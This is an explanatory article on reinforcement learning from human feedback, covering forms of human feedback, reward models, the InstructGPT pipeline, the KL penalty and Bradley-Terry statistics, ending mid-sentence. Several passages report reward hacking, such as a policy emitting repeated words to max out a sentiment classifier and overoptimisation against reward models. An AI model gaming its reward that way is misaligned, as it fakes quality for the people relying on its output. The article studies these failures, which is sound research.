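# Human feedback for reinforcement learning: from absolute scores to comparisons and reward models

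## Scores, comparisons and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Early on, it was used mostly in simulated robotics and video games, and it became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, still under revision) describes the method as an answer to problems that are hard to specify. RLHF is now one part of "post-training", the work that turns a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant. It is used mostly for style and subtler preferences that no program can check, while a newer part of post-training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is used for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

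### Learning from a reward

A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats a language model's prompt as the situation and its response as the action. The policy is the probability $\pi(y|x)$ of producing response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average reward. This takes many trials, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used two million in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

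The rules of chess supply a reward, since a win counts for more than a loss, but no such rule defines a good answer to a question. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that success is often hard to define formally, and that systems trained on a flawed reward formula tend to exploit its loopholes, which is called reward hacking.

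ROUGE, a standard formula for scoring summaries, can mislead. It counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one a person wrote. Ziegler and colleagues compared a model trained on 60,000 human judgements with a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The imitation model had the higher ROUGE score, but labellers, the people paid to judge the outputs, preferred the other model's summaries for 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles. The labellers' judgements were also an imperfect guide. The model they preferred mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the team suspected that some labellers were just checking for copying as a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate.

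People can often recognise a good answer even when they cannot define one, and Liu and colleagues add that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Kaufmann and colleagues give several reasons not to have people supply the reward directly: somebody would have to judge every trial, training would stall until they did, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. The usual solution is a reward model, a second model trained on a limited set of human judgements to give any response a single number. The policy then trains with that number as its reward.

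### Five ways to judge the same answers

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the policy produces three responses:

- **A:** "Air scatters the blue part of sunlight more than the red, so blue light reaches your eyes from every direction."
- **B:** "Rayleigh scattering."
- **C:** "It reflects the sea."

A labeller could judge them in any of the following ways. The best-of-four choice needs a fourth response, D: "Nobody knows."

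| Form of feedback | The labeller's task | A possible judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score (rating) | Grade one response on its own, here from 1 to 7 | A gets 6, B gets 4, C gets 1 |
| Pairwise comparison | Pick the better of two responses | A over B |
| Ranking | Order three or more responses from best to worst | A, then B, then C |
| Best-of-four choice | Pick the best of four responses | A |
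| Graded comparison | Pick the better of two and choose a step for how much better | A slightly better than B; A much better than C |

There are variants. A thumbs-up button is an absolute score with only two grades, and some comparison screens offer a tie.

The forms differ in how much they record. A ranking of three responses gives three pairwise comparisons (A over B, A over C, B over C), and a ranking of $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$, so nine responses give 36. A best-of-four choice also gives three, because the chosen response is preferred to each of the others, but it doesn't rank those three. Ziegler and colleagues used four options because a labeller who has already read a long prompt can judge several responses to it with little extra effort. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked labellers to rank four to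 nine responses, also to save time.

A score has no reference point, so the labeller has to keep a standard in mind from one response to the next. In a comparison, each response is a reference point for the other, but each judgement yields little information. Rankings yield more, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that they also require more mental effort.

Comparisons also don't record whether a response is good in absolute terms. Lambert stresses that the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown. If the policy had produced only C and D, one would still have been preferred or the two would have tied, whereas two scores of 1 would have recorded that both were bad.

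### Order and size

Ordinal feedback only ranks the options, while cardinal feedback also shows how much they differ. In a race, the finishing places are ordinal and the times are cardinal, so only the times show whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute.

Pairwise comparisons and rankings are ordinal. A 1-to-7 rating is ordinal too, despite its numbers, unless its steps are equal, so that moving from 1 to 2 marks the same gain in quality as moving from 6 to 7. Nothing about the scale guarantees this, but anyone who averages ratings assumes it. Graded comparisons fall between ordinal and cardinal, because "much better" is a bigger gap than "slightly better", but by an unknown amount.

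A second difficulty is that people use the same scale differently. Suppose four labellers score responses A, B and C.

| Labeller | Raw scores | Mean | Spread | Standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7, 6, 5 | 6 | 1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Second | 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Third | 7, 4, 1 | 4 | 3 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Fourth | 7, 6, 1 | 4.67 | 3.21 | 0.73, 0.41, −1.14 |

The first two labellers put the responses in the same order, but their raw scores conflict badly. The first labeller's worst response gets a 5 and the second's best gets a 4, so if their scores are pooled to train a model, the first labeller's C ranks above the second's A. Standardising recovers the agreement. It subtracts each labeller's mean from their scores and divides by that labeller's spread (here the sample standard deviation), which gives both labellers 1, 0 and −1. The division matters for the third labeller,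 who uses the whole scale, because subtracting the mean alone would leave their scores more spread out than the others'.

Standardising does not work for the fourth labeller, who ranks the responses in the same order as everyone else but stretches the scale unevenly. No subtraction or division will make those scores match the others. Standardising also assumes that every labeller saw responses of about the same average quality. If one labeller happened to draw a poor batch and honestly gave it low scores, standardising erases that information.

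Ziegler and colleagues ran into these problems in an early version of their project, which asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10. They had to normalise the ratings because two good labellers would often differ by "a (noisy) monotonic transform", meaning that they ranked outputs in roughly the same order but spaced their scores differently. Scores also drifted during training as labellers got used to the changing outputs. The team switched to asking labellers to choose among four outputs, though they granted that a rating can, at best, carry more information per label. This account comes from working experience, not a controlled trial of the two methods.

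### The standard pipeline

The usual method follows InstructGPT, a set of models that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. Developers first train a language model on supervised examples, then collect human judgements of its outputs, train a reward model on those judgements, and use the reward model to train the policy.

Labellers first wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. This supervised stage produced a model whose responses were worth judging in the later stages. Labellers then ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts.

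The reward model began as a copy of the supervised model with its last layer removed, so that it could output one score for a prompt and response instead of predicting the next word. Training adjusted it so that the difference between two responses' scores predicted which one the labeller had preferred, using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of a preference depends on that difference. Xiao and Zhu (2026) note in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that, oddly, the reward model trains on pairs of responses but in use gives each response its own absolute score.

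That conversion is what lets comparisons drive reinforcement learning at all. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) makes the point that a raw preference is not a signal a reinforcement learning algorithm can use, whereas a rating communicates the reward directly. A reward model can train on ratings too, though, so the choice of feedback form and the decision to use a reward model are separate matters. (Some later methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the pairs themselves.)

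In the last stage, the policy answered prompts from a new set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the responses, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation raised the probability of high-scoring responses in small steps. People did no labelling during this stage. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's responses. Labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

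One more part keeps the last stage from going wrong. A reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that trains against it without restraint will drift towards whatever it overrates. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the model it started from. In the version of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy trains on

$$\text{net reward} = r(x,y) - \beta \left[ \ln \pi(y|x) - \ln \pi_0(y|x) \right]$$

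where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the price. The bracket equals the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the response has become. Averaged over the policy's own responses, it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Hence the name, KL penalty.

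Suppose training has made a response 100 times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so with $\beta$ at 0.1, the value the team used for news summaries, the penalty is 0.46. The team had scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 across the starting model's responses. The response therefore needs almost half a standard deviation of extra reward to offset the penalty.

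The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind on which the reward model's scores are valid, and it keeps them varied. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) lists preventing reward hacking and preserving the model's command of language among its purposes. Ouyang and colleagues use it to counter overoptimisation, training so hard against a reward model that its score keeps rising while real quality falls.

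Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to get high scores from an automatic classifier of positive reviews, without the penalty. The policy produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier scored as 99.97% positive.

The penalty is better at keeping text fluent than at keeping the policy to its intended goal. In one run by the same team, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language in force. Overnight, the policy learned to write coherent text of the sort that labellers had been told to rate lowest. A stronger penalty also has drawbacks. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to win back performance that their models had lost on standard language tests, the reward fell significantly, and performance on two of the tests never fully recovered.

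### Intent, stated preference and predicted preference

In the blue sky example, the person who typed the question might be a physics student who has forgotten a term, in which case response B is exactly right. A labeller who sees only the prompt may picture a curious child and pick A, and a reward model trained on many such choices will also score A higher. The student's wish is the intent, the labeller's recorded choice is the stated preference, and the reward model's score is a predicted preference, the only one of the three that the policy trains on.

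Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to infer what the user wanted, but acknowledged that the labellers could guess wrong because they had not written the prompts. They describe the result as alignment to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the labellers and the researchers themselves.

The step from stated to predicted preference can be measured. The team split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices of labellers they had not trained on, against 72.4% for those they had. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another. These results are not evidence about the step from intent to stated preference, because the people who wrote the prompts took no part in the judging.

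A flaw in the stated preferences can also pass through the reward model to the trained model. InstructGPT tended to hedge. Asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The team suspected that the cause was its instructions, which told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. Labellers may have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model would then have learned to score such answers highly.

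Even a reward model that predicts people's feedback accurately has to express it as one number. *RLHF Deciphered* points out that this assumes some hidden reward function governs the feedback, and Lambert says that a reward model at best compresses many qualities into a single scale. Labellers also have to combine different qualities into one judgment when one summary is more accurate and another covers more. When Ziegler and colleagues judged summaries themselves, they agreed on the best of four only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

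Anyone building such a system has to choose between scores, which can record more information, and comparisons, which require less consistency from the people judging. The reward model is meant to spare people from judging millions of trials, but how much work it saves has to be measured, counting the work of making the judgements that train it. The hardest question is how much of what people want is lost when they express it as labels and the model turns those labels into a number, particularly once a policy is being trained to increase that number.

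## How the main systems collected feedback, 2008 to 2022

In the earliest of these systems, people gave numerical ratings. Other researchers were working with comparisons by 2011, and OpenAI trained language models on them from 2019, though ratings remained in use. In their papers, the builders describe what they asked people to do and usually give a reason in a sentence or a footnote. Most of these reasons come from experience on the project, and only a few from a test.

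### Praise and punishment

Knox and Stone (2008) designed *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) to let a person teach a learning program quickly without knowing how it learns. The trainer watches the agent (a system that acts in an environment) and sends positive or negative signals, which the software turns into numbers. They tested it on the puzzle game Tetris. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) gave trainers about 10 minutes of practice before a session of about 15 minutes, and wrote a script to read aloud to trainers with no background in computer science.

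TAMER uses regression to fit a model that predicts the trainer's signal, a number, from the situation and the action. When the agent acts too fast for a person to grade each move, the software divides a signal among the last few moves. The agent then takes whichever action has the highest predicted signal. This in effect treats each signal as a judgment of the move's long-run worth, whereas a reinforcement learning system would normally add up rewards over future moves. The Tetris agents learned to clear an average of more than 50 lines by their third game, roughly ten times as fast as the best agents that learned without a trainer. TAMER therefore had a reward model, trained on absolute scores, nine years before the comparison-based system that OpenAI's later projects built on.

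Its regression works well only if the same action in the same situation earns about the same score throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels for punishments (scolding, a mild electric shock) and rewards (praise, treats).

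The researchers had scripted all three rounds, so the dog learned nothing. In the first two rounds, one group of trainers saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green, a second saw an "alright" dog that avoided the green by a roundabout route, and a third saw a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the last round every dog took the roundabout route, so all the trainers scored the same first step.

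| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean score for the same step in round three | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. Those with the "alright" dog punished it for doing what it had done twice before. Individual scores varied a lot, with standard deviations of 20 to 25 points. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups could easily be chance, but the "bad" group clearly differed from both. The researchers had also told trainers at the start how good their dog was, which probably made its past behaviour weigh more heavily than it would in ordinary use.

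A fixed scale fails when a trainer's scoring changes as the agent improves. Suppose a trainer gives a move +10 early in training and −18 later, equally often. A regression that assigns the move a single number will settle on −4, which is wrong at both stages. Standardising corrects for differences between people's scales, so it doesn't help when one person's scale changes during a session. Trainers also tend to praise a good move less once the agent has learned it, and a regression then lowers the move's predicted value. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot trial in which this could make a TAMER agent unlearn what it had been doing well.

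Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), still collects numbers but interprets them differently. It treats a score as an estimate of the action's advantage over the agent's current behaviour:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total future reward expected from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total expected from following $\pi$ throughout, including for the first action. If three actions have $Q$ values of 1, 2 and 3, and the agent nearly always takes the worst one, $V$ is about 1 and the middle action's advantage, $Q - V$, is about +1. That advantage drops to about −1 if the agent nearly always takes the best action, because $V$ is then about 3. The dog trainers' scores show the same change of sign.

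COACH uses each score directly to make a recent action more or less likely. It applies the score to an action the agent took slightly earlier, because people take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. The team used it to teach a physical robot five behaviours.

Comparisons offer another way to handle a judge whose standard shifts. If the judge becomes 20 points stricter about both items, the better one is still preferred. MacGlashan and colleagues collected no comparisons, so their experiment shows a weakness of scores but not that comparisons do better.

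### The star ratings that failed

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tried to improve a translation model by training it on logged ratings from eBay users, who had scored machine translations of product titles on a five-star scale. There were about 148,000 ratings for some 70,000 titles, but they were too unreliable to produce a significant improvement. The team did succeed when they trained the model on an indirect signal from users' behaviour in cross-language product searches.

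The team thought the human ratings were the likely problem, because similar learning methods had worked on product titles when a program simulated the feedback (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback*). This explanation is reasonable, but it concerns one set of ratings by ordinary users of a website, and the project had no comparisons from the same users. A trained labeller with written instructions might use five stars far more consistently.

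Comparisons would also have been awkward to collect there. A shopper sees one translation, and Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler note that a site can't expect users to judge an alternative as well. Despite their faults as training data, ratings suit products that show users one output at a time.

### Early work on comparisons

Reinforcement learning from preferences goes back at least to 2011, when Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag published a method for learning a policy from them. They published a second method in 2012. That year, Fürnkranz and colleagues also set out a formal framework for the problem, and Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli proposed learning from comparisons between two stretches of behaviour.

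*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes these methods as limited to small problems. Akrour's group asked for judgements of whole runs and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Wilson's group used no human judges. They generated "preferences" from the same statistical model that their method assumed, so the results could not show whether the method would work with people.

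### Clips of one or two seconds

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train much larger systems: simulated robots with dozens of moving parts, and agents that played Atari games using only the screen. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. With a method like COACH, a person would have to watch all of it, because the agent learns only while someone is giving feedback. The team instead trained a reward model on a small number of comparisons and used it to score the rest of the practice.

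The judge saw two short video clips of the agent, each lasting one to two seconds, and had four possible answers:

- **One clip is better.** The software recorded a full vote for that clip.
- **The other clip is better.** The software recorded a full vote for that one.
- **Tie.** The software recorded half a vote for each, which trains the reward model to score the two clips about equally.
- **Can't tell.** The software threw the pair away.

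Three processes ran at the same time, none waiting for the others to finish:

1. The policy played the game or moved the robot, and trained on the rewards that the reward model predicted.
2. The software cut pairs of clips from this recorded behaviour and sent them to a person.
3. The reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far.

The policy therefore kept producing new behaviour for people to judge, and their judgements kept changing the reward. At the start there was no trained policy, so people compared clips of random behaviour. On the robot tasks, these early comparisons made up a quarter of the total. The team then asked for comparisons less often as training went on.

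The reward model was an ensemble, usually of three models. Each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the policy's reward was the average of their normalised outputs. The software also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips people compared, by drawing ten times as many pairs as it needed, having each model predict the winners, and sending people the pairs on which the predictions differed most.

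The contractors were told to "select the one in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in the clip. For a robot called Hopper, the first priority was for its centre to move to the right, and height was the tiebreaker. Atari contractors had to play each game for five minutes before judging clips from it. They were to ignore a player's remaining lives and progress through the game, because the two clips usually began from different situations and one player might just have had a better start.

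On these tasks, the contractors applied a standard that the researchers had written, rather than their own tastes. The researchers could check the results against the game's score or the simulator's reward, which they had hidden from the agent. This made the tasks a clean test of the method, but it is much easier to apply a rule about moving to the right consistently than to judge consistently which of two summaries is better.

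The instructions given to the people comparing clips could change the result. For a robot called Ant, people were told to put standing upright first, and the policy trained on their comparisons did significantly better than one trained on artificial comparisons computed from the true reward. The team thought the preference for upright robots had given the policy a useful intermediate goal. In the game Qbert, the policy trained on human judgements never got past the first level, possibly because clips of a second or two were too confusing to judge.

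The team also taught Hopper to do backflips, which nobody had a reward formula for. The researchers judged the clips for this task themselves, in less than an hour.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) used comparisons mainly because it was "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores", especially for the simulated robots and for new behaviours such as the backflip. The paper doesn't report how many people tried both methods, or how much their consistency differed.

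### From clips to text

Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models and asked labellers to choose the best of four responses. According to a footnote, they avoided scores because people in early experiments had found it hard to make consistent fine distinctions "when asked for an absolute number", and because comparisons had proved almost as useful in tests on synthetic tasks. The team's abandoned 1-to-10 ratings had also drifted as labellers got used to a changing policy, which one would expect from the virtual dog experiment.

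Another objection to ratings was that they made careless workers harder to detect. The team hired labellers through Scale AI, which mixed test questions with known answers into the work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. If most honest ratings are 7s and 8s, a worker who types 7 every time without reading will look fairly accurate, while one who always clicks the first of four responses will match the known answer only about a quarter of the time. This is a good practical reason to prefer choices, whether or not honest people find them easier.

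The choices were still noisy. Two labellers picked the same best response only 38% of the time when choosing the most positive continuation of a story, and 46% of the time when choosing the best summary of a Reddit post. Guessing would give 25%. The team attributed the noise to ambiguous tasks and to collecting labels continuously while the policy trained. By the time the checks identified a careless worker, some of their labels had already been used to train the reward model.

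In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries and changed how they managed the work. They sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches. New labellers were paid to train on a shared set of examples. For some comparisons, they were shown immediately afterwards which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. The researchers paid by the hour, answered questions in a chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers.

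Before seeing the original post, the labeller read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. The labeller then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. The team trained the reward model only on which summary the labeller preferred and ignored the degree of confidence.

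On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, which is about the same given the margins of error. Across the whole training set, the team estimated that labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time.

Guessing is right half the time with two options and less often with four, so moving from four options to two raises the agreement expected by chance. The table below therefore adds, in brackets, how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement each figure covers. For example, 77% covers 27 of the 50 points between chance and 100%, which is 54%.

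| Reddit summaries | Options | Researchers with one another | Labellers with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 4 | 61% (48%) | 38% (17%) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2 | 73% (46%) | 77% (54%) |

After this adjustment, the researchers were about as consistent with one another in both projects, but the labellers agreed with them much more in the second. This suggests that the training and supervision of labellers caused the difference more than the form of the question did. The comparison is rough because the two projects judged summaries from different models, and the second left out pairs that either judge had called a tie. In the earlier paper, labellers' agreement with the researchers is also given as 46% (28% after adjustment) in the main text but 38% in the appendix. The gap between the projects is large with either figure.

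This kind of agreement shows that labellers had learned the researchers' standard. Stiennon and colleagues defined their goal as producing summaries that were "as good as possible, according to our judgments".

The team also checked whether labellers' criteria changed over time. Comparisons cancel out a judge's growing strictness, but not a change in what the judge values, such as starting to prefer brevity to coverage. Most batches therefore included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from an earlier model that stayed fixed. A shift in labellers' preference between the two would probably have meant that their criteria had changed, but the preference stayed roughly constant.

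The paper supports the choice of comparisons over ratings with one footnote, which cites a 2019 study by Li, Weston and Roller on evaluating dialogue systems.

### Rankings for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues had people rank four to nine responses at a time instead of comparing two, and extended the tasks from summarization to almost anything a customer might ask. They hired contractors who had passed a screening test, which measured, among other things, how closely their rankings and their flagging of sensitive text matched the researchers' own. These contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second group, which had not taken the test and produced no training data, agreed 77% of the time, so agreement at this level doesn't seem to have depended on the screening.

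The instructions changed during the project. Contractors were to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A contractor who followed the instructions perfectly could therefore rank the same two responses in opposite orders on the two occasions, so the "human preferences" that a reward model is said to capture depend partly on the instructions.

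The labelling screen encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but the team dropped tied pairs when training the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had kept tied pairs, and thought they gave the reward model significant information as long as they weren't too common.

Ouyang and colleagues gave no reason for preferring comparisons to scores, and said their method followed the two earlier summarisation projects. By 2022 the choice had become a convention, at least at OpenAI. Paul Christiano was an author of all four papers, from the Atari work to InstructGPT, so the shared use of comparisons reflects one group's accumulated experience more than four independent findings.

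### The ratings that remained

In 2019, the year Ziegler and colleagues abandoned ratings, Böhm and colleagues trained a reward function on human ratings of about 2,500 news summaries. Stiennon and colleagues later reported that people preferred summaries from a policy trained with this reward function to summaries from one trained to raise ROUGE, which measures word overlap. Ratings could evidently train a useful reward model for text.

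Stiennon and colleagues also used ratings to test how well their Reddit-trained models summarised news. Those models wrote summaries about half as long as the ones from models trained on news, which made direct comparison difficult. Labellers instead graded each summary from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Written rules defined the scores; for example, a summary that stated anything missing from the original, however small, could get at most 5 for accuracy.

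They graded Reddit summaries in the same way and found that the larger model trained on human feedback earned a perfect 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, against 23% for the human-written summaries. They could not have measured how often summaries earned a perfect score from comparisons alone.

InstructGPT's labellers also rated responses, which they saw one at a time. They gave each response an overall quality rating from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. They ranked the responses only after grading all of them. The team used the ratings as metadata and to evaluate its models, but trained the reward model on pairs from the rankings.

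InstructGPT's labellers scored responses before ranking them. Someone who has just given one response a 6 and another a 4 has largely decided how to rank them, so InstructGPT's success is weak evidence about whether people judge better when they compare than when they score.

### Reasons tested and reasons stated

The builders did test several of their choices, though rarely the choice between scores and comparisons.

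| Choice | Reason | What the builders reported |
|---|---|---|
| Clips instead of single frames | A person learns more from each clip | Tested on simulated robots, where single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons |
| Asking throughout training | The policy moves on to behaviour that early examples don't cover | Tested on robots, games and text, with a benefit on some tasks and none for text style |
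| Asking about pairs that divide the ensemble | These answers should be the most informative | Tested on robots and games, and harmful on some tasks |
| Four options or a ranking | Saves labellers' time | Stated without figures |
| Comparisons instead of scores | People give them more consistently | Stated from experience, with tests only on artificial judgements |

Christiano and colleagues chose the length of their clips based on how long people took to judge them. They found that judges needed a while to understand even a very short clip, but that beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to the length of the clip. They tried to use the shortest clips within that range.

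They had good evidence for collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them all at the start, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. Ziegler and colleagues later found that labellers preferred summaries from a policy trained with continuous labelling about 65% of the time, although the team had too few training runs to rule out luck. Stiennon and colleagues still moved to batches to get better labels. Many of their later batches included summaries from newer policies, so they kept at least part of the benefit of continuous labelling.

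The evidence is weakest for the claim that people compare more consistently than they score. Christiano's team tested training on comparisons against training on scores, and Ziegler's team ran its synthetic tasks, but in both cases a formula supplied the judgements. A formula always gives the same behaviour the same score, whereas people can become stricter as the policy improves or favour one part of the scale. Tests like these can show how much information is lost when a score becomes a choice, or which signal a model learns from more easily, but not whether people are more consistent when choosing, because they leave out the human inconsistency that was the reason for using comparisons.

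## The statistics that turn comparisons into a reward

A comparison records only which response won, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every response. OpenAI's teams got that number from a method psychologists and statisticians worked out decades earlier to rate handwriting, food and chess players. The method depends on judges being inconsistent. If they pick A over B nine times in ten, A is probably much better, and if they split evenly, the two are about equal.

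### From choices to a scale

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that a person who compares the same two samples of handwriting on different occasions doesn't always prefer the same one. He proposed that a sample's apparent quality varies from one look to the next, following a bell curve around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever sample seems better at the time. The better sample therefore nearly always wins when the typical values are far apart, but often loses when they are close.

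The win rate therefore shows how far apart the two samples are. In Thurstone's simplest case, every sample's apparent quality varies by the same amount, independently of the others, and

$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\, x_{12}$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are the typical values, measured in standard deviations of that variation. $x_{12}$ is the win rate converted to a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 76% becomes 0.71 and 84% becomes 1. A sample that wins 76% of the time is one standard deviation better than the other. The formula gives only the distances between samples, so one sample has to serve as the zero point.

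Thurstone's general formula also covers correlated variations. A judge in a generous mood sees both samples as better than usual, which largely cancels out in a comparison. Contrast has the opposite effect, because an unusually fine sample can make the one beside it look worse, which makes the measured distance between them too large. Thurstone thought this effect was slight for things as complex as handwriting.

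In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a formula that is easier to work with. Each item has a positive "worth" $w$, and the chance that A wins is its share of the pair's total worth:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B}$$

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits Ernst Zermelo with first proposing the formula, for chess, in 1929. He works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons. The worths that best fit the results are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. They imply that version 2 should beat version 1 in 83% of comparisons, and it won 112 of 140, or 80%. Nobody compared version 3 with version 4, but the worths predict that version 3 would win 62% of the time. A statistical test gave no reason to doubt the fit. In Bradley's experience, the formula usually fitted food and consumer tests well, and when it didn't, one of the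 items often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

The reward is the natural logarithm of the worth. Writing $e^{r}$ for $w$ gives the form in which reward models use the formula:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between the two rewards into the probability that A wins. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance, a gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Each extra unit multiplies A's odds by $e$, about 2.7. Conversely, if labellers picked A over B 73% of the time, A's reward would be about 1 higher than B's. According to Bradley, Thurstone's bell curve and the logistic function give very similar results on the same data.

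Christiano and colleagues compare the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Their judges compared video clips, so the researchers added up the predicted rewards for every moment of each clip before applying the formula. This let the reward model learn to score single moments from judgements of whole clips.

### Training on a single judgement

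In RLHF, a pair of responses usually gets one judgement, so nobody observes a 73% win rate. Training instead adjusts the reward model to make the choices that labellers actually made as probable as possible. For one pair, the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

The table shows how the loss depends on the gap between the two scores. The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals one minus the probability and sets how hard one training step pushes the scores apart.

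| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted chance of the labeller's choice | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 5.01 | 0.99 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

In the blue sky example, suppose the reward model scores "Rayleigh scattering" (B) at 2 and the fuller explanation (A) at 0, but the labeller chose A. The model gave that choice a 12% chance. With a step size of 0.5, one training step raises A's score by 0.44, to 0.44, and lowers B's by the same amount, to 1.56. The predicted chance of the labeller's choice rises to 25%. This calculation adjusts the two scores directly. In practice, the step changes the network's weights, so the scores of other responses shift too.

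If the model had already scored A 5 points above B, the push would have been about 130 times weaker. The model therefore soon learns little from easy pairs, and learns mostly from the pairs that it misorders or scores almost equally.

This becomes a problem when a labeller clicks the wrong button on an obvious pair. The loss treats the slip as a serious error by the model and applies almost the full push. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is, so they assumed that 10% of answers were random:

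$$P(A \text{ over } B) = 0.9\,\sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) + 0.05$$

The predicted chance now stays between 5% and 95%. When the chosen response scores 5 points below the other, the push drops from 0.99 to 0.11, so a label that is probably an accident has little effect on the model. When the chosen response scores only 2 points below, the push is still 0.60, so the model still learns from its ordinary mistakes.

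### A language model that outputs one number

A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, and its output layer turns that list into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, the list has 1,280 numbers and there are 50,257 possible tokens. To make a reward model, they put a new layer on top, with random starting weights, that returns a single number. Liu and colleagues write it as

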